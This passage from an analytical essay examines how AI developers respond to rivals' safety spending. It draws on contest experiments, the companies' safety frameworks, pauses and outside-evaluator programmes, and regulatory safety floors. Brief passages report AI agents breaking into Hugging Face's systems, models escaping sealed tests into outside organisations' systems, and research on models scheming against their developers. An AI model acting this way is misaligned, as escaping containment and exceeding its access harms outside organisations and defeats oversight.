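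It also assumes that a unit of safety spending buys the same protection however capable the system is. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models safety as harder to achieve as performance improves. In its model, developers choose simultaneously how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. When performance makes safety much harder to achieve, cheaper computing power for everyone raises the risk, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety removes. In that case, a first mover that put its budget into speed would do more damage than the tables show.

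Jensen and colleagues ran their model both with each developer able to cause a disaster independently and with only the winner able to cause one, and their conclusions sometimes reversed between the two versions. For example, suppose one developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does. Giving cheap computing power to the more worried developer is reliably better than giving it to the rival when only the winner can cause a disaster, but not when either developer can. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computing the outcome for many combinations of assumptions, but did not prove them.

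The developers in the model are equally capable and move only once, so the model has no laggard racing to catch up, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. If developers moved repeatedly, they could punish a rival for speeding up. That might support far more safety than any outcome in the tables, but the developers could instead undercut each other.

Finally, w measures only what a developer stands to lose. Even in the safest row of the table with unequal stakes, the probability of disaster is 29%, and both developers accept this because neither counts the harm to anyone else.

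## What second movers do in rent-seeking experiments

In the models so far, a second mover chooses the reply with the highest payoff for itself. In a contest for a prize, this means spending less when the first mover has spent a lot. Economists have tested this assumption by having students bid in turn for money, and the second movers often did not choose the reply that would have earned them the most.

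In these experiments, the first mover commits to a bid that raises its chance of winning a prize, or its share of one, so the bids correspond to spending on speed. The student participants could not spend on safety and faced no shared disaster, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety.

### Three players in four orders

Nelson and Ryvkin ran an experiment with 333 students at Florida State University to test Hinnosaar's predictions about early movers and total spending. In each round, groups of three competed in a lottery contest for a prize of 240 points. Each student had 240 points to spend on the contest and kept whatever they didn't spend.

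Each student played 25 rounds under one of four orders of play. They kept the same place in the order throughout but met different opponents each round, drawn from a fixed group of nine. One randomly chosen round determined their pay, which averaged about $21 including a $7 participation fee. The table shows average spending over all rounds, with players who moved at the same time averaged together.

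| Order | Predicted spending by each player | Observed spending by each player | Predicted total | Observed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 53, 53, 53 | 85, 85, 85 | 160 | 255 |
| One, then two | 90, 45, 45 | 89, 71, 71 | 180 | 231 |
| Two, then one | 68, 68, 45 | 76, 76, 68 | 180 | 220 |
| One at a time | 86, 63, 40 | 64, 62, 80 | 189 | 206 |

The predicted totals rise from 160 to 189, while the observed totals fall from 255 to 206. The differences between neighbouring rows are not statistically significant. The downward trend across all four orders is significant in the last five rounds (p = 0.011) but not quite over the whole experiment (p = 0.071).

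When the students moved one at a time, the third player spent 80 points, twice the predicted amount. The first two had spent less than predicted, which made it worthwhile for the third to spend somewhat more, but the best reply to their average spending was only about 48 points.

First movers learned to spend less. In the last five rounds of the one-at-a-time order, they spent 60 points on average, below the predicted 86, and the total for all three players fell to 182. By then, only the students who chose simultaneously still spent significantly more in total than predicted.

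### Why later movers did not give way

People in contest experiments usually spend more than theory predicts, which economists call overbidding. One explanation is that they enjoy winning as well as the money. Nelson and Ryvkin estimated this joy of winning from the students who chose simultaneously. These students' spending in the last five rounds fits a player who values winning at about 120 points more than the prize.

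If winning was worth 360 points to everyone, the later movers in the other three orders spent about what theory predicts. But the first movers spent between 60 and 80 points in the last five rounds, well below the predicted 101 to 135, depending on the order.

A first mover gains from a very high bid only if it makes the others bid less. Nelson and Ryvkin estimated how later movers responded to the bids they saw and found little sign that high bids had this effect. In the contests with one first mover and two followers, their estimates imply that each follower spent about 68 points if the first mover spent 50, and about 73 if it spent 100. The best replies for the original prize would have fallen from 54 to 42.

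Given how later movers were estimated to respond, the most profitable bid for a first mover was 72 points with two followers, 83 when two players moved first, and 82 when players moved one at a time. These figures count the joy of winning as part of the payoff. In the last five rounds, first movers spent 80, 68 and 60 points, respectively. Their spending did not differ significantly from the most profitable bids, but the estimates are imprecise, especially the one for players moving one at a time, which has a standard error of 37.

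Nelson and Ryvkin attribute the later movers' behaviour to reciprocity. A second mover who thinks the first has been too aggressive may bid aggressively in return, even at some cost, or may dislike ending up with less. They also mention that an unsure second mover might copy the first mover's bid because it looks reasonable. Later movers may also have wanted to teach first movers to spend less, which could work because the same few people met repeatedly in the same roles.

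The evidence offered for reciprocity is mainly that players in different positions spent similar amounts on average, but this would also happen if later movers largely ignored earlier bids. The first mover's bid explained only 1.5% of the variation in the two followers' bids, and earlier bids explained no more than 2.5% in any order of moves. Almost none of the estimated effects were statistically significant. A weak average response could still hide some players who matched a high bid and others who withdrew.

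Nelson and Ryvkin also point out that nobody knows what would have happened if first movers had kept bidding high. Later movers might have escalated further or eventually given way. Either way, they think total spending would probably have been higher when players moved in turn, as the theory predicts.

### Equal rivals who drop out or fight back

Brookins and colleagues had 176 students at the University of South Carolina play 30 rounds of two-player sequential contests. The students kept the same role throughout and changed opponents each round within groups of eight. In one version, the prize was worth 500 points to both players, so each should have spent a quarter of it, or 125 points.

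In the second half of that version, first movers spent 251 points on average and second movers 208, down from 452 and 354 in the first half. Even with practice, first movers lost an average of 14 points per round while second movers gained 55, though this difference was not statistically significant. Theory predicted a gain of 125 for each.

Brookins and colleagues found that 176 of second movers' 360 replies in the second half amounted to dropping out, matching the first mover or narrowly outbidding it. The rest were more scattered. Of the 176, 86 gave the second mover at most a 10% chance of winning, including 64 bids of zero. Another 33 gave it exactly an even chance, and 57 gave it a slightly better one, up to 60%.

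If the first mover spent 250, a typical first bid, the second mover's best reply was to spend about 104, for an expected profit of 43. Matching the bid or spending nothing gave an expected profit of zero. The best reply is a compromise between competing and withdrawing, and many students seem to have preferred one or the other.

In two other versions of the experiment, each player's prize varied from 100 to 900 points. Players knew their rival's prize in one version but not in the other. Second movers again spent far more than predicted, averaging 208 points rather than the predicted 89 when prizes were public, and 198 rather than 104 when they were private. They also often dropped out, matched the first mover or narrowly outbid them.

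When prizes were public, second movers spent nearly 0.4 points more for each extra point in their own prize. They spent only about 0.2 points more for each extra point the first mover had spent, and this effect was only marginally significant. As in Nelson and Ryvkin's experiment, second movers' average bid did not depend much on the first mover's bid. Second movers usually started to cut back when the first bid was high enough, as theory predicts, but from a higher level than it predicts.

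First movers seemed to follow an even simpler rule. In all three versions, they spent about half the value of their own prize on average, which is twice the theoretical optimum when both prizes are equal. They also spent about 36 points less after a win than after a loss, other things being equal, while second movers made no such adjustment.

*An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests* (Fonseca, 2007) also found that equal players overspent. Students at Royal Holloway competed in pairs for a prize of 200 points, with a new opponent in each of 30 rounds. Theory predicted that everyone would spend 50 points. Over the last ten rounds, first movers spent 80 on average, and students who chose simultaneously spent 85.

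The order of moves made no difference to payoffs, as Linster's neutrality result predicts, even though students did not spend the predicted amounts. First and second movers could both expect to earn about 15 points per round, almost the same as students who chose simultaneously but far less than the predicted 50. Second movers again tended either to outbid the first mover or to drop out. Their spending differed from the best reply by 54 points on average, which lowered their expected payoff by 26 points.

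### When a first mover should drive its rival out

In another version of Fonseca's experiment, each point the stronger player spent counted as much as 2.33 points from the weaker one. When the stronger player moved first, theory predicted that it would spend 86 points and the weaker player would spend nothing.

Stronger first movers spent an average of only 64 points in the last ten rounds, about the same as the 62 that stronger players spent when both players chose simultaneously. Yet in about 40% of rounds, the first mover spent between 60 and 100 points and the second mover then spent zero or close to it. In many other rounds, second movers spent very large amounts.

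Weaker players lost very little by dropping out, because even the best reply to a bid of 64, about 23 points, would have earned them less than 4 points on average. To get an even chance of winning, they had to bid about 150. Fonseca suggests that replies were less aggressive than between equals partly because punishing a stronger first mover took so many points.

Stronger players could expect to earn about 83 points when they moved first and 74 when both players moved at the same time. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.073). Theory predicted 114 and 98. The stronger player resembles an AI front-runner whose computing power produces more progress per dollar. These results suggest that such a front-runner could sometimes, but not reliably, discourage a laggard by committing first.

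Weimann, Yang and Vogt (2000), in *An experiment on sequential rent-seeking*, gave equal players a different reason to give up. As Fonseca describes their contest, it raised each bid to the power of 8 before calculating the chances of winning. A player that spends 20% more than its rival then wins 81% of the time, compared with 55% in a lottery contest. The exponent has the same role as α in Polborn's model.

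For a prize of 100, this formula implies that a first mover should spend about 69. The second mover could not then profit by spending any amount, so it should drop out and leave the first mover with a gain of 31. But Weimann and colleagues found that second movers did better than first movers.

According to Fonseca, first movers in this contest tended to bid either very high or very low. Some second movers answered a high bid with zero, as predicted, but others bid so much that both players could expect to lose money. In the example above, matching the bid of 69 would give each player an expected loss of 19. At least in a laboratory, some people will evidently risk a sizeable financial loss rather than be pushed out of a contest.

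Bidding low was also risky for the first mover. With an exponent of 8, a second mover can answer a bid of 5 with 10 and win more than 99% of the time. Weimann and colleagues concluded that this risk of exploitation stopped players from settling on low spending by both sides, which would have been fair and best for the pair.

### How second movers treat restraint

The second mover's response to a low bid matters most for a developer that wants to slow down. Hörtnagl, Kerschbamer and Stracke (2019), in *Competing for market shares*, studied this response with 120 students at the University of Innsbruck. Pairs of players split a prize of 144 points in proportion to what each spent. Some pairs chose simultaneously and others in turn. Each student played a single round, then 12 rounds with the same new partner.

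Theory predicted that every player would spend 36 and earn 36. In the single round, first movers spent 29 on average and earned 11, while second movers spent 59 and earned 45. Players who chose simultaneously earned 38. Moving first therefore lowered earnings, although a first mover who spent 36 would have earned 36 against a rival that maximised its own earnings.

These averages combine first movers who bid low with others who bid high. Of the 40 first movers, 28 spent less than 36, which Hörtnagl and colleagues interpret as an attempt to cooperate. The table shows how second movers replied to each group. The best replies are calculated from the average first bid in each row.

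| Situation | First mover spends | Second mover replies | Best reply | First mover earns | Second mover earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round, low first bid | 8 | 49 | 26 | 18 | 68 |
| Single round, high first bid | 86 | 79 | 25 | −7 | −14 |
| Repeated rounds, low first bid | 11 | 31 | 29 | 35 | 67 |

When the first mover bid low in the single round, 25 of 28 second movers outspent it, and 18 of those 25 spent more than their own best reply. When the first mover bid high, second movers spent almost as much and both lost money. First movers therefore earned more by bidding low (18 points) than by bidding high (−7 points), but bidding low left them far behind their rivals.

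Wanting to punish aggression cannot explain why second movers overspent after a low bid. A dislike of unequal earnings can't explain it either, because the extra spending increased the gap. Hörtnagl and colleagues argue instead that many players care about their relative standing, meaning they value earning more than their rival. In their model, the second mover subtracts α times its rival's earnings from its own, and its best reply to a first bid of x₁ becomes

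x₂ = √((1 + α)·144·x₁) − x₁.

At α = 0, this is the ordinary best reply. A higher α makes the second mover spend more whatever the first mover does. At α = 1, the second mover cares only about the difference between the two players' earnings. It would then answer the average low bid with about 40 points, which is more than the ordinary best reply of 26 but still below the observed 49. Concern for relative standing may therefore be only part of the explanation.

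Second movers were less exploitative when they faced the same partner for 12 rounds. They still earned about twice as much as first movers who bid low, but their average reply was close to the best possible reply. Both players spent less than 36 in 42% of rounds when they moved in turn, compared with 31% when they chose simultaneously. Even in these low-spending rounds, the second mover usually spent at least as much as the first, and earned 75 points on average, compared with 49 for the first mover.

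Hörtnagl and colleagues suggest that exploitation fell because a first mover could retaliate against a partner who took too much. But the students had all played the single round before the repeated ones, so experience may explain some of the change. The repeated game is the better comparison for AI developers because they face the same few rivals repeatedly. Still, a developer that expected one training run to decide the race might behave more as students did in the single round.

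### Why the experiments disagree

Overspending was much smaller when players shared the prize. In Hörtnagl and colleagues' experiment, students who chose simultaneously spent 34 points in the single round and 44 in the repeated rounds, against a prediction of 36. The equal players in Fonseca's experiment spent 85, against a prediction of 50. Hörtnagl and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the shared prize, since earlier studies had found less overspending when players divide a prize than when one takes it all. Their students also had about six minutes to practise with different pairs of bids before playing for money.

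Whether the prize is shared also affects what punishment achieves. When players share a prize, a second mover that overspends always reduces the first mover's earnings. When one player takes everything, overspending only lowers the first mover's chance of winning, so the first mover may still win. Competition between AI developers for customers is more like a shared prize, while a race in which the first company to reach some capability takes most of the market is more like a contest with one winner.

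The neutrality result for the order of moves covers only two equal players, so Fonseca's finding that payoffs stayed the same doesn't conflict with Nelson and Ryvkin's finding that total spending fell. With three players, the predicted rise in total spending depends on later movers spending less in response to earlier movers' spending, which they did not do.

A high exponent makes both restraint and escalation more extreme. In a lottery contest, where the exponent is 1, a player that spends half as much as its rival still wins a third of the time, but with an exponent of 8 it wins less than 1%. This may be why Weimann and colleagues found a second-mover advantage between equals, while Fonseca found none. An ability gap, by contrast, makes fighting back expensive for only one player.

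Students kept the same role throughout these experiments, though it is unclear whether this was true in Weimann and colleagues' experiment. Fixed roles let first movers learn what replies to expect, but give them no experience of moving second. Developers are likely to experience both positions, as Anthropic and OpenAI may have done with their delays in late 2026. A company that exploits a rival's restraint may then have to consider how the rival will respond when the company itself shows restraint.

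### If the bids were speed spending

Many students who moved second did not cut back after seeing a high first bid, though they would have done best in the contest by doing so. In Brookins and colleagues' contest with equal prizes, the average reply was 208 points, while the best reply to the average first bid was only about 104. If a developer with a fixed budget responded in the same way to a rival's heavy spending on speed, it would spend money on speed that it could have spent on safety.

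The students who dropped out are an exception. A developer that gives up the race could put everything into safety, but this would do little to protect anyone from its faster rival's system unless the rival adopted its safety research.

A first mover that shifts money from speed to safety is in effect making a low bid. In the single round of Hörtnagl and colleagues' experiment, second movers took advantage of low first bids, but the pair's total spending still fell. It averaged 58 points after a low first bid, compared with 67 when both chose simultaneously and 165 after a high first bid. A cautious first mover might therefore slow the whole race while losing ground to its rival.

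Nelson and Ryvkin's results also weaken the argument, based on Hinnosaar's theory, against making developers announce their computing budgets. Students in their experiment spent less in total when they saw more of each other's bids, because first movers learned that high bids did not discourage anyone.

Students kept any points they did not spend, so none of them had to choose between winning and protecting themselves. A shared danger would make it riskier to respond to a fast rival by speeding up, and might have made second movers more careful. But the experiments give little reason to expect that they would care only about safety. Second movers punished low contributions in the shared-good experiment by Gächter and colleagues, and players in Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race tended to respond to unsafe choices with unsafe choices of their own.

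## What AI developers have done after a rival moved

In the experiments, second movers knew what the first mover had spent, whereas AI developers have to guess. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published the day Anthropic announced its delay, that it increasingly makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Rivals can see mostly policies, pledges and pauses, which show whether companies' announcements move together but reveal much less about whether their safety spending does.

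### What a rival can observe

According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Developers also publish system cards, which report the tests and safeguards for a particular model, and they announce some of their pauses. These disclosures let a competitor learn what a company intends to do and some of what it has done, but not what it spent.

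A few figures on safety spending are public. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports Anthropic's plans with the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives a cost for OpenAI's monitoring of its models. The table adds two disclosures about the late-2026 pauses.

| Company | Public figure or claim | What a rival still doesn't know |
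|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, as does Accenture | What the money will buy, and how much Anthropic would have spent anyway |
| Anthropic | Dozens of engineers moved to safety and security teams, with more than 100 other employees to follow | How many people those teams already had, and how long the newcomers will stay |
| OpenAI | New monitoring costs about 20% in extra computing | What the rest of its safety work costs |
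| OpenAI | Its September pause had "a real competitive cost" | How large that cost was |

These figures are in different units and cover different activities, so they don't show which company spends more. Anthropic's $1 billion averages $200 million a year, but converting OpenAI's 20% into dollars requires knowing how much computing it applies to. The share of computing power that each developer gives to safety would be more useful, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information about computing and training as commercially sensitive.

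OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, which is sensitive data. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI wants to use it, alongside other tests, to set shared limits on capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify the values, because they come from OpenAI's internal code. Even from a perfect measure, rivals would learn OpenAI's position in the race but not how much it spends on safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, better knowledge of positions can make a race more dangerous.

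### A clause about careless rivals

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it described how it might respond if a rival moved first by releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, it wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". The framework is the policy OpenAI uses to manage the most serious risks from its models.

OpenAI set itself four conditions for the adjustment. It would confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

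The clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards, within limits, when a rival is careless. Because it doesn't apply when a rival is careful, it isn't a plan to free-ride. The condition about overall risk makes most sense in the weakest-link case. If an attacker can already do the damage with the rival's unprotected system, OpenAI's safeguards prevent little of it. If each system could cause a separate disaster, weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add to the danger, and the condition would rule them out.

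Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In theory, such a clause could also discourage recklessness. In the two-by-two example with x = 7, the first mover chose High because it knew the second would respond to Low with Low. But this works only if that response would hurt the first mover. A company that has already decided to release a dangerous system may not worry much about the added risk from OpenAI's response, though it might dislike facing a faster competitor.

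OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, as Constantin reported. In July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI still applied the framework in *Path to Astra* and linked to the April 2025 announcement. It judged that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards because of this ability, not because of anything a rival had done.

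Should OpenAI ever invoke the clause, its promise to say so in public would provide unusually direct evidence of matching.

Anthropic's policy also takes competitors into account. In February 2026, the company rewrote it to make pausing depend on its lead over them. This condition concerns Anthropic's position in the race rather than its rivals' safeguards, and it resembles the model in which a front-runner can invest more in safety when it is further ahead. A company with such a policy may stop pausing because a rival has caught up, even if that rival is very careful.

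### The evaluator pledges

One developer did answer another openly in September 2026. Amodei committed Anthropic, without waiting for anyone else, to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", in a passage quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes this as a response to Anthropic. (Mowshowitz is the blogger cited earlier as thezvi.)

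Anthropic moved first by committing to give outside evaluators access, which takes staff time and exposes company secrets. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, so it had a month to see what Anthropic had delivered.

The table compares the two programmes. Some details of Anthropic's programme come from Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. The details of OpenAI's programme come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

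| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR (six people), with SecureBio and Accenture | METR, Apollo Research (six people), Transluce and Goodfire |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to the pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Contact with staff | Employees may share almost everything with METR | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with an employee who is not pre-approved |
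| Limits on information | No user data, legal information or model architecture | Depends on the evaluator; each sees what OpenAI agrees its task requires |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic may ask it to black out narrow, predefined categories | Evaluators publish after OpenAI has removed confidential information |

OpenAI's programme is broader in that it names four organisations with different tasks, but most critics thought it fell short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's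 promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz also concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment, though he welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within it. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what it could not examine. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

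Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, has close social ties to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. If he is right about the last point, Anthropic's first move was a promise it could take back, so a second mover had less reason to treat it as settled.

The September exchange is good evidence that OpenAI matched a promise, because Altman repeated the substance of a specific and unusual commitment soon after Anthropic made it. The November programme is harder to interpret. By then both companies had signed a White House accord in which they agreed to independent outside assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its programme to that accord, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge. California had also just sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of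 control. ITPro concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, whereas Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing it to. The accord is voluntary, so OpenAI had some choice about how far to go, but it would probably have had reasons to admit evaluators even if Anthropic had not gone first.

The gap between the pledge and the programme could be a form of corner-cutting. Altman's promise earned OpenAI immediate credit and required almost nothing of the company, while giving real access risks leaks and embarrassing findings. A second mover in that position benefits from making the same promises as its rival while doing only part of what the rival does.

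Free-riding explains little here, because METR's work at Anthropic doesn't make OpenAI's models safer, except through methods that METR can reuse. Both companies draw on the same small group of evaluators, so if METR is as short-staffed as Gyges claims, one developer's commitment could even leave METR with less time for the other.

### Pauses and statements of support

When compared, OpenAI's delay in September 2026 and Anthropic's in November look like a first move and a matching response.

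The companies' reasons make this doubtful. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links OpenAI's pause to security incidents involving its own systems. Anthropic says it decided to delay independently of any security incident. If that is accurate, security incidents were not a common cause of the pause and the delay, but at least two explanations remain. Anthropic may have felt freer to wait because OpenAI had already lost time, or it may have been acting on Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down.

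Companies can also become more careful at about the same time because their models reach similar capabilities. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards after they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. Similar test results would have led to a sequence of similar announcements even if none of the companies had read the others'. The incidents of 2026 also gave Anthropic and OpenAI reasons to tighten their controls that didn't depend on what the other was spending. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed tests and entered the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI reported further cases in which its models reached the public internet during evaluations by outside testers.

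Regulation is another shared cause. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. Other developers subject to the same rules may publish similar documents, and the order of publication may reflect little more than how long each company's legal review takes.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working on a safety framework together for several weeks, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). If the companies plan some of their safety measures together, a later announcement of those measures isn't a reply to an earlier one, even when it appears weeks afterwards. OpenAI's essay of 30 November came out hours after Anthropic's, and OpenAI is unlikely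 to have written its detailed proposals in that time.

Statements of support are weaker evidence than pauses. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, as InfoCom reports, but their support didn't commit them to any spending. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, objected that calls for stricter safety could help the leading laboratories keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. A laggard that shares his view would see a front-runner's caution as a competitive move and might resist new standards instead of matching them, even if it didn't want less safety overall.

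The public record probably makes matching a rival's caution look more common than it is. Companies announce pledges and pauses because caution improves their reputation, but a developer that cut its safety budget after a rival's pause would have no reason to tell anyone. Release dates don't show whether a company sped up in response to a pause either, because a model released during the pause was mostly built before it.

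### Using a rival's safety research

Free-riding is more plausible when the first mover has committed to safety research by publishing it.

Rivals could use some of what developers publish straight away. On 18 November, OpenAI described safeguards for three stages of a model's life, from research through internal use to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It trains models in an environment cut off from the internet, stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has escaped, and can halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction. A competitor could copy this design without repeating the incidents that led to it, though it would still have to build the system and pay to run it. Like the firm that waits in Choi and colleagues' model, a rival can also learn from accounts of incidents which precautions fail,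 without having those incidents itself.

Outside evaluators spread knowledge too. Apollo had earlier tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, and published the results. OpenAI supplied the models, and every other developer can now use the findings. Other developers will learn less from Goodfire's work under the new programme, because Goodfire will publish only some of its findings, which are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

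Developers also exchange information privately. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that very few details of how they do it are public. The paper's reasons for such sharing include avoiding redundant work and raising the lowest standard of safety in the industry. When one company's research replaces another's, whether the second company is free-riding depends on what it does with the resources it saves, which could go into other safety research or into faster development.

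Borrowed research can either replace a developer's own work or add to it, as an invented example shows. In Varian's model, a second mover that values safety at 10 would cut its own spending from 10 to 6 if the first mover published a result worth 4 units of safety. If the first mover instead published a method that doubled what each unit of the second mover's spending achieves, the second mover's payoff would be 10 ln(2g) − g, where g is its own spending. This is still highest at g = 10, so the second mover would spend as much as before and have 20 units of safety.

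The result changes if the benefit of safety levels off faster. Let the second mover's payoff be −100/s − g, where s is its total safety and g is its safety spending. Without help, it again spends 10, which gives it 10 units of safety. If a rival's published method doubles the effect of its spending, so that s = 2g, its best choice is to spend about 7.1 (29% less), which gives it 14.1 units of safety (41% more). A developer that cuts its safety budget after a rival publishes has therefore not necessarily become less careful.

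One case from October 2026 fits the second pattern slightly better than the first. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, and organised it around five values. The change echoed Anthropic's use of a written constitution, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. If OpenAI did borrow the idea, it did not treat Anthropic's work as a complete solution. It said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new values and that it was exploring new training methods to instil them. But the resemblance is the reporter's observation, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it would have spent on the same problem if Anthropic had published nothing.

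Published research may also reduce other companies' safety spending indirectly. OpenAI tightened its controls after public incidents. If a rival's research prevents small failures at other companies, it makes them safer but also removes some of the events that lead managers, customers and governments to demand more safety spending. This effect would be hard to detect, because it would require estimating what companies would have spent after failures that never happened.

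### Data that would separate the explanations

A researcher would need to track each developer's spending on safety and on speed separately to tell these explanations apart. The table shows the expected change in a second mover's spending under each explanation after a first mover increases its safety spending.

| Explanation | Second mover's safety spending | Second mover's speed spending |
|---|---|---|
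| Free-riding | Falls, mostly on research it can borrow | Need not change |
| Cutting corners | Falls, including on precautions for its own models | Rises |
| Matching | Rises | Falls if the budget is fixed |
| Common response | Rises, but would have risen without the first mover | Depends on the incident or rule |
| No response | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Matching and a common response look almost the same in this table. A researcher could separate them only by finding a change in one developer's safety spending that was unrelated to events affecting the others. Anthropic's six-week delay may come close, if the company decided on it independently of any incident. The most informative figures would be the computing power and staff that OpenAI, Google and other rivals gave to safety in the months before and during the delay, compared with any plans they made before learning of it.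 The comparison would still be imperfect, because the same companies had recently signed the White House accord and were discussing safety with each other.

The dates of safety spending decisions matter as much as the amounts. A company may announce a pledge weeks after deciding on it, so a researcher would need to know when managers approved each budget and whether they discussed a rival at the time. Minutes of those meetings could show matching or free-riding even where total spending had hardly changed.

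Companies are unlikely to publish such records, but embedded evaluators might see some of them. Anthropic says it gives evaluators deep access to information it can't release, so that they can publish evidence and reasoned conclusions based on it. An evaluator working at several developers could report how the share of computing power devoted to safety had changed at each without disclosing the amounts. It would need to report research and precautions separately, since a developer may well match a rival on one and free-ride on the other. If a company spent more on securing its own models after Anthropic's delay but less on alignment research, its total could stay the same, and a report of the total alone would miss both changes.

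## Rules and agreements that change the incentive

A developer that moves second can respond to a rival's caution by spending less on safety, unless something has already fixed its budget. A regulator can limit this by committing to a rule, such as a minimum level of safety, before either developer moves. Developers can also bind each other, for instance by making their spending conditional or agreeing to share the winner's profits. Some of these remedies fail because a developer finds a way to profit from them.

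### Minimum standards in a supply chain

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, shows how a safety rule can make a product less safe. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both of them. The two companies then agree on how to split the revenue. Next, the generalist commits to a safety level β₀, which the specialist sees and raises to a final level β₁. Either company can walk away, which leaves both with nothing.

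In the simplest version, revenue equals final safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue evenly, the generalist's payoff is β₁/2 − β₀² and the specialist's is β₁/2 − (β₁ − β₀)². The first and last rows of the table come from the paper's example, and the others follow from the same formulas.

| Floor | Generalist's safety | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
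|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Generalist 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Generalist 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A safety floor of 0.49 that applies only to the specialist reduces the product's final safety from 0.50, its level without a floor, to 0.49. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it adds no safety itself and leaves all of it to the specialist. With an even split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety in this way, and a floor just above 0.375 reduces it by a quarter.

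In the paper's own calculation for the 0.49 floor, the companies renegotiate the revenue split to maximise their joint payoff. The generalist then takes 88% of the revenue and adds 0.245 of safety, leaving the specialist with a payoff of zero. Final safety is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some floor for the specialist alone will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. In a larger example with three specialists, who also choose how well their products perform, a floor for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three markets.

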